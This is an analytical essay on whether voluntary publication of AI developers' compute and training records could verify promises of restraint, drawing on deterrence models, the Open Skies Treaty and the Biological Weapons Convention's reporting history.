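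| Activity | Share of chip time | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 50% | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning models named in advance | 20% | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Experiments below the agreed threshold | 25% | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained | 5% | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| Total | 100% | 1.45 × 10^26 |

The unexplained 5 percent is about 2.7 times the computing used in Marin's entire 535-billion-parameter training run, but only about 7 percent of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the example of a testable promise. A developer that hid 5 percent of its computing in every six-week period would need about 19 months to complete a forbidden run of that size. A gap this small is therefore tolerable if the promise concerns frontier-scale pretraining for six weeks, but not if it bans a kind of research that needs few chips.

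Weekly or daily figures would help outsiders interpret the gap. If all 100,000 chips stopped reporting for about two days, the likely cause would be a power failure or a software fault, which customers might have noticed too. If 5,000 chips reported nothing for the whole six weeks, the gap would be the same size but would look much more like a separate project. A careful cheater could imitate random faults by moving the hidden work from chip to chip, though this would make the work somewhat less efficient.

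The ledger also depends on the developer's report that the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed. If they actually ran at 45 percent, the developer could hide 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the visible gap, and every row would still add up. Outsiders would need detailed performance records, or a test on the same hardware, to notice. Part of a forbidden run could also be mislabeled as small experiments unless someone checked what those jobs were.

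Chips that the developer never declared do not appear in the ledger. With another 30,000 chips at a secret site, the developer could perform 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the same six weeks, six times the unexplained amount. It could also close the 5 percent gap in the ledger for its declared chips, and readers would see nothing wrong, because the secret chips would be missing from both the total and the rows. To find them, someone would have to count the developer's chips independently, for example by tracing sales.

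## Weighing the incentives to cheat

A developer that considers hiding chips or leaving a training run out of its disclosures will weigh what it could gain against the chance and consequences of being caught. If getting caught is likely enough and the consequences are severe enough, even a developer with no scruples will keep its promise.

### A simple deterrence model

Let G be the gain from cheating if nobody finds out, L the loss if somebody does, and p the probability of detection. Keeping the promise counts as zero. A cheater can then expect (1 − p)G − pL on average, which is negative when

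p > G/(G + L).

Suppose a secret training run would gain a developer $4 billion if it went undetected. If the loss from being discovered, L, is $1 billion, the probability of detection, p, has to be above 0.80 to deter cheating. If L is $9 billion, p has to be above only about 0.31. At a p of 0.5, cheating gains the developer $1.5 billion on average when L is $1 billion, but loses it $2.5 billion when L is $9 billion. The formula assumes that the developer estimates p correctly. A developer that underestimates p may cheat even when p is above the threshold.

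In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and gets away with it, and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and restarts its own program. The gain from cheating undetected (G) is therefore 0.7 and the loss from being caught (L) is 1.5, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and did not estimate them.

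This level of deterrence might not reassure a nervous government, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring.

Detection also has to come early enough for a response. In Gan's example, if the lagging country cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stayed paused. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so if the lagging country started cheating two years in, it would need only 5.74 months. Monitoring that had a 32 percent chance of catching the cheating in time at the start would have a 17 percent chance after two years.

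### Why publishing alone deters weakly

Voluntary publication may leave both p and L low. A rational cheater cheats where the checks are weakest, so p is only as high as the chance that somebody finds an undeclared site. If that chance is 10 percent, L has to be more than nine times G to deter cheating, or more than 36 in the example where G is 4.

L is low because nobody has agreed to impose a penalty. A developer that breaks its own publication policy may get bad press and lose some customers, but no inspector can demand an explanation. It also can't lose its competitors' restraint if they never slowed down.

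Harack and colleagues argue that cooperation requires enforcement as well as detection, and they compare wars with cyberattacks. A country that invades another knows the victim will recognize the attacker and probably fight back. Victims of cyberattacks often can't tell who is responsible, which makes retaliation less credible and helps explain why such attacks are so common. A gap in a training log is similarly ambiguous.

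Even a severe penalty deters little if nobody expects it to be used. Under Plan A, the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI computing, but would lose their own as a result. A critic of *AI 2040* objects that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes by less drastic means. In the scenario, when the two countries disagree about research on AIs that learn on the job, their presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other.

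The same critic doubts that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the only sign of a dangerous AI project might be a dispute among experts. Each government might therefore doubt that the other would act on a real violation, and fear that the other would act for an unrelated reason, such as believing that its own economy depended less on AI chips. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would improve significantly on the present situation, and invited the critic to propose a better one.

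In the deterrence model, the less likely the penalty is, the higher the probability of detection, p, must be to deter cheating. Suppose a cheater who is discovered either loses 90 or only has to stop cheating. If the chance of the penalty is one in ten, the average loss, L, is 9 and the required p is 0.31. If the chance is one in 90, L is 1 and the required p is 0.80. Total research transparency could make p very high for declared work, but it would not make the penalty more believable.

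### Who volunteers

The developers that adopt a publication policy are unlikely to be typical. Suppose two of 20 developers are secretly breaking a promise of restraint. Ten of the honest ones publish their records, which are all clean. Both cheaters are among the ten that don't publish, so the share of cheaters among the developers outsiders can't see has risen from 10 percent to 20 percent. Anyone who took the clean records as evidence that the silent developers were also complying would be misled.

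Developers without much of a lead also have good reason to volunteer, because they give up little by publishing their methods and may learn a lot if others follow. Marin and Ai2, the most open developers so far, are nonprofits with models well behind the frontier. A leading company that published everything would give stronger evidence of its goodwill, because it would be giving up something valuable, but its records would reveal little about its competitors.

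Countries face a similar choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) says that if a large enough lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, a country that expects to fall behind may welcome monitoring, but the leader has no incentive to take part. *AI 2040* also says that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal.

Their critic doubts that China sees itself that way. China may be only eight months behind the United States in AI models, and it leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. If each government expects to win, neither will be eager to volunteer.

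### Withdrawal when secrecy becomes valuable

A developer can also abandon a voluntary policy. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training and data in 2020, and in 2022 Google published a detailed study of how compute, data and design affect a model's capabilities. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* cites both as examples of a norm of open publication that the American industry has since lost. Developers presumably stopped publishing such details because they had become too valuable to share.

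Suppose openness is worth 1 unit a month to a developer because it attracts staff and goodwill, while the secrets it gives away are worth 0.5. The developer will publish for years. If it then finds a way to automate most of its research, secrecy might be worth 50 units that month, and it will stop publishing. Even three years of clean, honest records would be a poor guide to what the developer does next.

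The temptation to cheat may rise toward the end of a project in other fields too. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a limited number of visits and a party that may cheat several times. In its example, a state diverts nuclear material in stages and gets the highest reward once it has enough for a bomb. Compliance in the early stages, when cheating brings little, is therefore weak evidence that the state will comply in the last stage.

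A developer's withdrawal from voluntary transparency could at least serve as a warning, though an ambiguous one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), a state can leave an agreement openly by shutting out the monitors and then arming. The other side can see this and respond at once, whereas covert cheating might go unnoticed for a while. But a developer that stopped publishing could give innocent reasons, such as a new security policy or a lawsuit. Outsiders would have to decide whether to treat the change as a violation without any prior agreement that it was one.

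A notice period might reduce the advantage of defecting first, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats as a key to whether an AI agreement is stable. If a developer had to keep publishing for 90 days after announcing its withdrawal, its competitors would have time to resume their own work. But the developer could ignore a purely voluntary notice period when the stakes were high, just as it could ignore the policy itself. A contract or a law would make the notice period more reliable.

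### Companies, employees and governments

The values of G and L also depend on who makes the decision.

| Decision-maker | Possible gain from cheating | Possible loss from discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Company | A lead over competitors, with more revenue and investment | Reputation, lawsuits and competitors' restraint |
| Employee who takes part | Pay, shares and work on the best models | Career, and perhaps personal liability |
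| The company's government | Military and economic advantage | The rival state's restraint, and credibility in later talks |
| Rival state | A chance to catch up or overtake | Sanctions, sabotage or a renewed race |

Employees are well placed to expose a company that cheats, but they share in its profits. A whistleblower also takes a large personal risk for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. There may also be fewer potential whistleblowers over time, because a company that automates its research needs fewer people to run a secret project.

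A government can reverse a company's incentives by ordering it to keep a project secret for national security. Publishing then becomes the risky choice, and concealment has official protection. The company could still release accurate records of its civilian work, but the order might forbid it even to list what it was withholding. Its executives might be unable to keep their promise of transparency even if they wanted to.

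State projects may bypass companies altogether, as the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program did. At a workshop described in IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered who would first build an AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. Assuming that the first such AI is American and arrives by 2035, they gave a project led by the US government an average chance of 34 percent, while the forecasters alone averaged 28 percent. Published company records would not cover such a project.

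### How openness can endanger an honest state

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain why even a state that is keeping its promise might refuse to open up. Monitoring may reveal more than whether a state is arming. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it.

Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If a state has a G of 4 and an L of 9, deterrence requires a 31 percent chance of detection. If the most intrusive access the state can safely grant gives only a 20 percent chance, no level of monitoring will satisfy both sides. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring carried no risk of exploitation, because the parties could increase monitoring until it deterred cheating,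 however strong the temptation.

Their main example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a reason for suspicion and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it was worried about Germany. The naval agreements of the period avoided this problem because spies could count large warships.

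The argument applies to AI most clearly where military and commercial work share the same chips. According to Daley, someone monitoring a large cluster could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security work. An analyst can infer the pace of a lab's experiments even from totals with no technical detail by combining them with hiring data, power use and satellite images. Future AI systems may also extract more from stored records than anyone can today.

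Publication makes this problem worse in one respect, because any intelligence service can copy a public archive, while an inspector can be bound to secrecy. Publishing by default is also nearly the opposite of what Daley wants, which is monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what the monitors collected and kept.

The danger is smaller for ordinary commercial data centers. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to pose little risk where civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports on the country's affairs, but much greater risk where the military owns the sites and the government conceals a lot. If that is right, publication would usually be safer for American companies than for Chinese ones, and Beijing might have reasons to refuse to publish even if it were keeping an agreement.

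The choice of what to limit also matters. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which might require access to many military bases. A limit on very large training runs resembles the production ban, while a ban on certain AI research is more like the ban on making weapons, because small teams could do the work at many sites.

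Harack and colleagues think that workable compromises are likely for most of the AI agreements they examine. For example, they expect businesses to object less than militaries to revealing exactly where their chips are. They also point out that monitoring reveals nothing new if the other side's spies already know everything it would show. But they are optimistic partly because of confidential verification tools, which a public archive doesn't use.

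Disclosing AI research can also directly improve a rival's own capabilities, a danger mostly absent from Coe and Vaynman's military examples. A rival that reads a new training algorithm can use it the same week, whereas one that reads a description of an air base may learn how to attack the base but doesn't acquire an air force.

### Can openness reduce the temptation?

Supporters of openness can reply that it changes G, p and L in the right direction. The AI Futures Project argues that sharing all algorithms would remove much of the prize for racing. If this cut G from 4 to 2 and L stayed at 9, the required probability of detection would fall from 0.31 to 0.18.

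Public records may also raise p by making checks cheaper. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) analyzes a game in which a citizen decides whether to commit a crime and an inspector decides whether to check. In equilibrium, crime is just common enough that the expected benefit of a check equals its cost. If a check costs 1 and catching a criminal is worth 10, citizens commit crimes 10 percent of the time. Harsher punishment doesn't change that figure, because the inspector responds by checking less often. Cheaper checks do reduce crime. AI systems can already read logs cheaply, and a company's competitors would gain a lot by exposing its cheating.

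Cheaper monitoring could also make an agreement last longer. In Gan's example, the two countries will pay for enough monitoring only until month 18.9 of the pause, after which it costs more than cooperation is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it until month 31.8.

A large audience is likely to notice cheating only if there is evidence of it in what the audience can see. If 1,000 people read a log and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of noticing a violation, the chance that at least one notices is 63 percent. If there is only a 20 percent chance that the cheating left any trace in the log, the overall chance of detection falls to about 13 percent, and even a million readers could not raise it above 20 percent. A small team that searched for hidden sites might do better.

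The argument about legal and reputational risk is more persuasive for companies. A company that publishes false computing totals creates permanent evidence of a direct lie, which it might have avoided by publishing nothing. If the company is publicly traded, investors who relied on those totals might sue. This could move L from 1 toward 9, making a modest chance of detection enough to deter cheating. However, the threat is weaker if the company omits a project without making a false statement, and it hardly applies to an intelligence agency, which has no shareholders.

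These benefits have to outweigh the help openness gives covert projects. A covert project can read everyone else's algorithms while keeping its own discoveries secret, so publication may raise its G even as it lowers the gain for everyone else. If G rose from 4 to 6, with L still at 9, the required probability of detection would rise from 0.31 to 0.40. In Gan's example, the lagging country initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Publication would presumably speed that spread and leave the leader less time to respond.

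*AI 2040* accepts that most algorithmic progress would leak, but expects that a covert project would be short of chips. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, its authors say that about 99 percent of the computing relevant to AI sits in large data centers that countries could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. Astral Codex Ten reports their estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would give the declared data centers about 66 times as many chips as any hidden ones.

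That is a good reply as long as the open projects keep advancing. During a pause they stop by design, so even a much slower covert project could eventually overtake them. The reply also depends on governments finding and monitoring the chips, which a voluntary publication policy does not require. The authors themselves put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

A developer that publishes its best algorithms now would help covert projects before anyone had limited their chips. Publishing chip counts and computing totals would help those projects much less, and the developer would still risk lawsuits and embarrassment if it lied about them.

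## What Open Skies achieved and why it broke down

Rival governments have tried deliberate openness before. The Treaty on Open Skies let member countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another and photograph any part of each other's territory. The treaty did not limit weapons, so the flights were meant to reassure members rather than enforce a promise of restraint. The United States and Russia took part for almost two decades before leaving.

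### From Eisenhower's proposal to the treaty

At a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other take photographs from the air. The photographs would have helped each side check the other's blueprints and notice preparations for a surprise attack. The same day, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, repeated his own proposal for control posts at large ports and railway junctions, according to an American document in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. Moscow rejected the flights as a cover for extensive spying (Arms Control Association, *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, 2021).

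President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989 and extended it to all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019) explains that Bush saw acceptance as a way for the Soviets to prove they were committed to real change. The Soviet Union no longer existed by the time 24 countries signed the treaty on March 24, 1992, and the treaty did not enter into force until January 1, 2002. *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Sokov, 2021) attributes the delay largely to Russia, where many people still regarded the flights as legalized spying. About 400 trial flights before then helped persuade Moscow that the system was useful. Membership eventually reached 34 countries.

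### How a flight worked

Each member had to accept a certain number of flights a year and could carry out no more than that number. The United States had a quota of 42, Russia and Belarus shared another 42, and Portugal had to accept only two. The members negotiated the distribution of flights every autumn in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which decided by consensus, so a single objection could block an agreement.

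The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) gives the full text, which regulates each flight in detail. If Canada wanted to photograph military bases in western Russia, it had to notify Russia and all the other members at the same time, at least 72 hours before its team arrived. Russia could insist on supplying the aircraft, and if Canada brought its own, Russian inspectors could examine it before the flight. Members had to certify each type of aircraft and its sensors in advance, and the cameras could have a resolution no better than 30 centimeters, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck.

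The Canadians had to reveal their route only once they were in Russia, at least 24 hours before takeoff. They could ask to fly over any point in the country. Russia then had four hours to accept the route or propose changes. It could propose changes only because of the weather, the condition of an airfield or a conflict with the treaty's rules. It could not use these changes to keep any place out of view.

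Russian monitors flew on the Canadian aircraft. After the flight, the crew sealed the film in front of officials from both countries, and both countries could send officials to watch a laboratory develop it. Russia received a copy, and any other member could request one. If Russia refused a flight, it had to send every member a written explanation within seven days, and the refused flight did not count against Canada's quota.

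### What the photographs showed

Treaty members had carried out 1,500 flights by early October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021) gives a total of 1,580 by the time Russia left. Russia took part in 69 percent of these, conducting 646 and receiving 449. NATO members had agreed not to fly over each other. The United States flew over Russia and Belarus more often than Russia flew over the United States, 181 times against 77 by a count Sokov cites.

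The best-documented use of the treaty in a crisis came in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer, 2018) reports that Western countries flew about 20 missions over the Russian side of the border between April and July. American satellites could presumably see the same forces, but governments are reluctant to publish images that reveal what their satellites can do. Western governments could share the Open Skies photographs across Europe without declassifying anything. *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* (Deep Cuts, 2020) argues that Russia would also have found the photographs hard to dismiss, because its own officials had helped to collect them.

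Open Skies flights did not stop the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the fighting soon made it impossible to fly near their border. In June 2015 the American official Rose Gottemoeller said that the United States had been unable to fly over either country near the border since a civilian airliner was shot down there the previous year (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Broken Treaties, Closing Skies* (2015)). The treaty's unarmed aircraft could not safely enter a war zone, where governments most wanted information.

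A later flight was useful mainly as a political signal. In December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, the United States flew a special mission over Ukraine. Michaelsen (2020), in *An Assessment of the Open Skies Treaty*, says that the flight carried people from Ukraine, Canada, Germany, France, Britain and Romania, and that the Pentagon said it reaffirmed the US commitment to Ukraine.

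Even in peacetime, the cameras could not see through roofs. The host knew three days ahead that a team was coming, which the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes gave it time to suspend a sensitive exercise. It also had a day's warning of the route, long enough to cover equipment. Spitzer concludes that the flights were suited to observing airfields, ports, barracks and missile sites, which change slowly, but not to catching brief activities. By that standard, they would have been well suited to observing data centers but not to detecting training runs, which operators could pause until the aircraft had left.

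Countries without spy satellites gained the most. The Baltic states used their yearly mission to photograph the nearest Russian military district. According to the OSCE, the European security organization that hosts the treaty's commission, most members did not own the necessary equipment, but they could join another country's flight or request its images. Bell and Wier add that many allies still remembered faulty American claims about Iraq and did not want to depend on Washington for intelligence.

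The United States gained less new information from the flights, but they had some advantages even over its satellites. Aircraft can fly below the clouds, and Bell and Wier say that a country gets three or four days' warning of a satellite's path but only one day's warning of an aircraft's route.

### Disputes over where aircraft could fly

Most complaints about the treaty concerned access. Kaliningrad is a small, heavily militarized part of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. In April 2014 a Polish mission flew 1,500 kilometers over it and severely disrupted civilian air traffic, although Russia had approved the route and had monitors aboard. Russia then limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometers, which the treaty did not allow it to do unilaterally. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*, the United States said that covering the whole territory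 required about twice that distance. Russia replied that 500 kilometers still allowed denser coverage of Kaliningrad than the American limit did of Alaska.

Another dispute concerned Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, a treaty member. The treaty prohibits flights within 10 kilometers of the border with a non-member country. Russia recognized the two regions as independent states after its 2008 war with Georgia, and from 2010 it applied this rule to its border with them. Other members couldn't accept the restriction without seeming to concede that the regions were no longer part of Georgia. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights over its territory.

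For some time the United States and its allies worked around the problem by using up Georgia's quota before Russia could request a flight. This failed in the negotiations for 2018, when Russia asked for a flight over Georgia and Georgia vetoed the entire distribution of quotas. None of the 34 members carried out a regular flight in 2018.

American officials also disagreed about Russia's new cameras. In 2015 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress he was "very concerned" about how Russia was using the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015) notes that some other senior defense officials did not seem to agree. In September 2018 the American delegation was the only one that refused to certify a new Russian aircraft with digital cameras, but it relented about a week later. Critics feared that Russia could extract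 more information from digital images by processing them. Bell and Wier reply that Russia could do the same with commercial satellite images.

From 2018 the United States restricted Russian flights over Hawaii and Alaska and stopped letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air bases. Russia reduced the number of air bases American flights could use (The Moscow Times, 2017). Each country's restrictions put pressure on the other but also reduced what both could see.

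Members did not need secret evidence to know which flights Russia, Georgia and the United States were restricting, because each restriction affected a request that another member had a right to make. They disagreed about whether the restrictions were justified, and the commission could not rule on this without the accused country's consent. According to Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, the United States reported only concerns about Russia's compliance until 2018, when it began calling Russia's conduct a violation.

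### The American and Russian cases for leaving

The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and it left on November 22. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited Russia's restrictions and said Moscow appeared to be using the images to plan precision strikes on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. In a statement quoted by Defense One (2020), he said Russia had "weaponized the Treaty." The U.S. Department of Defense also accused Russia of using the treaty to support propaganda. Pompeo offered to reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance within the six-month notice period.

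The claim about targeting is plausible but hard to assess from public evidence. Any photograph that shows what is at a base also shows where to aim, but this was already true when the United States proposed the flights, and Sokov points out that Pompeo was repeating the old Soviet objection to Eisenhower's plan. Leaving the treaty also hurt the United States less than its allies, because it could use its satellites instead. Its Open Skies aircraft were so old that in 2017 it completed only 64 percent of its planned flights over Russia. Twelve European governments said they shared the concerns about Russia's conduct but regretted the American decision to withdraw, and they continued to implement the treaty.

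Russia mainly argued that the American departure had made the exchange unfair. Russia could no longer photograph the United States, while NATO members could still photograph Russia and might pass the images to Washington. The treaty already restricted the images to members, but Russia wanted a further written guarantee. It also wanted confirmation that it could still fly over American bases in Europe. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia demanded legally binding answers on December 22, 2020, with a deadline of January 1, and 16 European countries rejected the ultimatum but remained willing to talk. The Biden administration told Moscow in May 2021 that it would not rejoin, and Russia left on December 18.

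Two leading Russian experts argued for staying in the treaty, because only 14 percent of Russia's flights had been over the United States. Staying would have preserved access to most of the information Russia collected. But Russia apparently could not accept that a rival might keep observing it without being observed in return.

The treaty is still in force among 32 countries, and the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* says its representatives still meet in Vienna. But Russia estimated that the area open to flights shrank by about 80 percent when the two largest members left. Graef reports that almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus. The remaining members are mostly allies with little reason to photograph each other, and at the end of 2021 they had not agreed on quotas for 2022.

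### Observer's choice and owner's choice

Under Open Skies, the observer chose where to look, whereas a developer that voluntarily publishes its records chooses what others see. Because of this difference, the treaty's collapse doesn't show that voluntary openness has no chance, and the fact that rival armies could open their territory doesn't show that AI companies can open their files.

Suppose a country has 200 military sites and keeps forbidden missiles in the open at one of them. Each year outsiders can see photographs of 40 sites, whoever chooses them. If the country chooses, it will always leave out the site with the missiles, so the chance of discovery is zero. If the outsiders choose 40 at random, they have a 20 percent chance of finding the missiles in the first year. With a fresh draw each year, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent, after five years. An outsider with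 a tip could go straight to the right site.

Open Skies also let observers choose where to look without relying on a list from the host. Canada could pick any point in Russia because Russia's borders are on every map. There is no such map of an AI developer's work, so outsiders could choose only from the developer's own list. Checking items on that list might expose a forbidden run that the developer had listed under a harmless name, but not one at a secret data center.

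Advance notice does much less harm with training records than with aerial photographs, provided the developer has already entered the records in an append-only log. An aircraft records only what is visible as it passes, so the host can hide something for a day, but the developer can't change last month's log entries when a request arrives.

### What a developer could copy

A developer could adopt several of the treaty's procedures without waiting for a treaty of its own.

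| Open Skies procedure | What a developer could do voluntarily | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The observer chooses the route | Let outsiders choose which records it publishes in full | Records that are not on its list |
| Annual quotas | Accept a fixed number of requests each month | An obligation to continue next month |
| 30-centimeter limit on cameras | Fix the level of detail in advance, such as each job's dates, chips and computing total, but no code | Other parties' agreement that this is detailed enough |
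| Officials from both sides aboard | Nothing comparable, unless it lets outsiders in | Independent evidence of where the records came from |
| Images available to every member | Publish each answer to everyone at once | Any control over who uses it |
| Written reasons for a refusal | Publish every request and refusal, with a reason, within seven days | A shared body in which to contest the reason |

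A public random number could select some of the records, so that nobody could accuse the developer of favoring friendly requesters. Rivals and foreign researchers should choose the rest, because they may have suspicions that random selection wouldn't take into account.

If a developer published its answers to requests for records, it could not give different audiences different answers. Small countries and independent researchers would also get the same material as a major intelligence agency, much as Open Skies gave countries without satellites the same images as other members. But Open Skies shared images only among its members, and Russia still left partly because it feared they would reach the United States, which had already withdrawn. Published answers would be available to every outsider, so a developer could safely answer only requests for records that are not very sensitive.

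A refusal is harder to interpret. In September 2019 Russia refused to let an American and Canadian mission fly over a large military exercise, saying heavy air traffic made the flight unsafe. That may have been true, but a country might also want to hide a military exercise. A developer's refusal to publish a record would be just as ambiguous.

A developer's refusal to share a job's record is stronger evidence of cheating if outsiders requested that record because of a tip than if they chose it at random. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10 percent chance that a developer is cheating. An honest developer refuses 5 percent of requests for good reasons. A cheating developer refuses requests about permitted jobs at the same rate, but refuses every request about a forbidden job, and 2 percent of the jobs on its list are forbidden. If the developer refuses a request chosen at random, outsiders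 should raise their estimate only to about 13 percent. If a tip led them to a particular job that is certainly forbidden if the developer is cheating, a refusal should raise their estimate to 69 percent.

Outsiders would then need a way to respond. Under Open Skies, a country whose flights were restricted could restrict flights over its own territory, but a journalist or a small country has no training records to withhold in return. Two developers with open records could retaliate against each other, but they might end up like the United States and Russia, with less to look at and the original question still unanswered. A developer could avoid this by promising in advance that an outside evaluator accepted by both sides will see any record it refuses to publish.

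## How unchecked declarations and inspected records fared in arms control

The Open Skies Treaty at least let a suspicious country choose where to look. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned germ weapons since 1975, governments send each other yearly reports that nobody has the right to check. These reports are probably the closest arms control precedent for relying on what each party decides to publish.

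### The yearly biological reports

In 1986, the treaty's members agreed to exchange the reports because the treaty had no inspectors and they wanted to reduce suspicion. According to Shearer, Potter and colleagues in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), the forms cover high-security laboratories, programs to defend against germ weapons, unusual disease outbreaks, scientific publications, relevant laws, past weapons programs and vaccine plants. A country can tick "Nothing to declare" on a cover sheet. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due on April 15, so other members may not hear about work done in January for 15 months.

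Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never settled whether their annual reports are compulsory. The 1986 agreement calls the reports "politically binding," which some governments take to mean that they must file and others that filing is voluntary. In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the members filed. Participation has risen since then. The head of the treaty's support unit said that a record 113 countries filed in 2024 and that 102 had filed by mid-August 2025 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) puts the membership at 189. Thirty-five countries have never filed.

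Most of these countries are probably not hiding anything. The first report takes the most work, because officials must find out which ministries, universities and companies do relevant research, and many have no legal power to demand answers. A missing report is therefore weak evidence about compliance, as Dye's model of disclosure would predict.

Shearer and colleagues counted 104 reports for 2023, of which 31 were public and the rest were open only to other governments. They also interviewed 53 experts, 38 of whom worked with national delegations. Several of the experts could not see why governments restricted the reports while routinely publishing similar or more sensitive information elsewhere. Some countries may have chosen secrecy years ago and never reconsidered it.

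Governments that can read the reports seldom do. The support unit counts the reports but has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyze them. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating them by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the treaty's budget. At a workshop in 2024, the support unit polled about 60 officials who act as their countries' contacts for the treaty. Only 7 percent said they regularly read other countries' reports, and 29 percent said they never did. The poll was informal, but these officials handle the reports as part of their job, so their colleagues presumably read even fewer.

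There is also no regular procedure for asking a country to explain an odd entry. Interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that they would like one, but worried that governments might see it as an audit and stop filing.

Many interviewees doubted that the reports were accurate and complete. Some expected governments to leave out anything incriminating, or anything that other countries could not learn elsewhere. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 involved countries that file regularly, so these criticisms did not come mainly from opponents of the system.

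The forms are also out of date. Members last revised them substantially in 1991, and the forms still focus on vaccine plants and the highest-security laboratories, although modern methods allow dangerous work in smaller, less secure facilities.

Many delegations said that compiling a report helped them learn what their own agencies and laboratories were doing, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone else reading it. That supports using records to prepare for verification, but the head of the support unit told members that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification."

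### What the Soviet Union reported

The Soviet Union filed its first report on October 13, 1987. It listed five Ministry of Defense laboratories, according to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996). The Soviet reports also named eight nonmilitary centers with maximum-security laboratories and listed two decades of published papers by military scientists, according to *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991). They included a military site in Sverdlovsk that the rules did not require Moscow to declare. Fewer than 40 countries had filed anything by then, so the Soviet Union looked more open than most.

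The Soviet Union was running a huge biological weapons program while its yearly reports said that it had only a defensive one. Lecture slides by Leitenberg, published by the University of Maryland's security studies center, CISSM, describe a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat with about 45 facilities, in addition to those of the defense and agriculture ministries. Soviet scientists made anthrax and plague bacteria that resisted several antibiotics.

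These reports listed some of the weapons laboratories at their true addresses but with false purposes, and omitted others. In February 1991 the US government told Congress that the Soviet declaration left out some of the facilities the government suspected (reprinted in UNIDIR 1991). American officials had been accusing Moscow of violating the treaty since at least 1984, but they could not prove it from the reports.

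Proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain and described the program. The American and British governments protested privately the following May, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, denied everything. When Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who would defect in 1992, brought the foreign ministry a draft reply to the protest, the deputy foreign minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true."

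In January 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted to "a lag in implementing" the Biological Weapons Convention. A year later the US government concluded that the Soviet biological weapons program had been "massive, and included production, weaponization, and stockpiling," and that the violation had lasted until at least March 1992. According to CISSM, the cheating succeeded for 18 years.

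Few insiders officially knew enough to expose the Soviet biological weapons program. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 employees, only 30 had clearance to know that the work was for offensive weapons. Managers told the others it was civilian or defensive. One senior scientist thought anybody but a child could have guessed the truth, but employees who had only guessed had less to report than those who had seen the plans. An AI developer could likewise tell most of its engineers that a forbidden training run was a permitted experiment.

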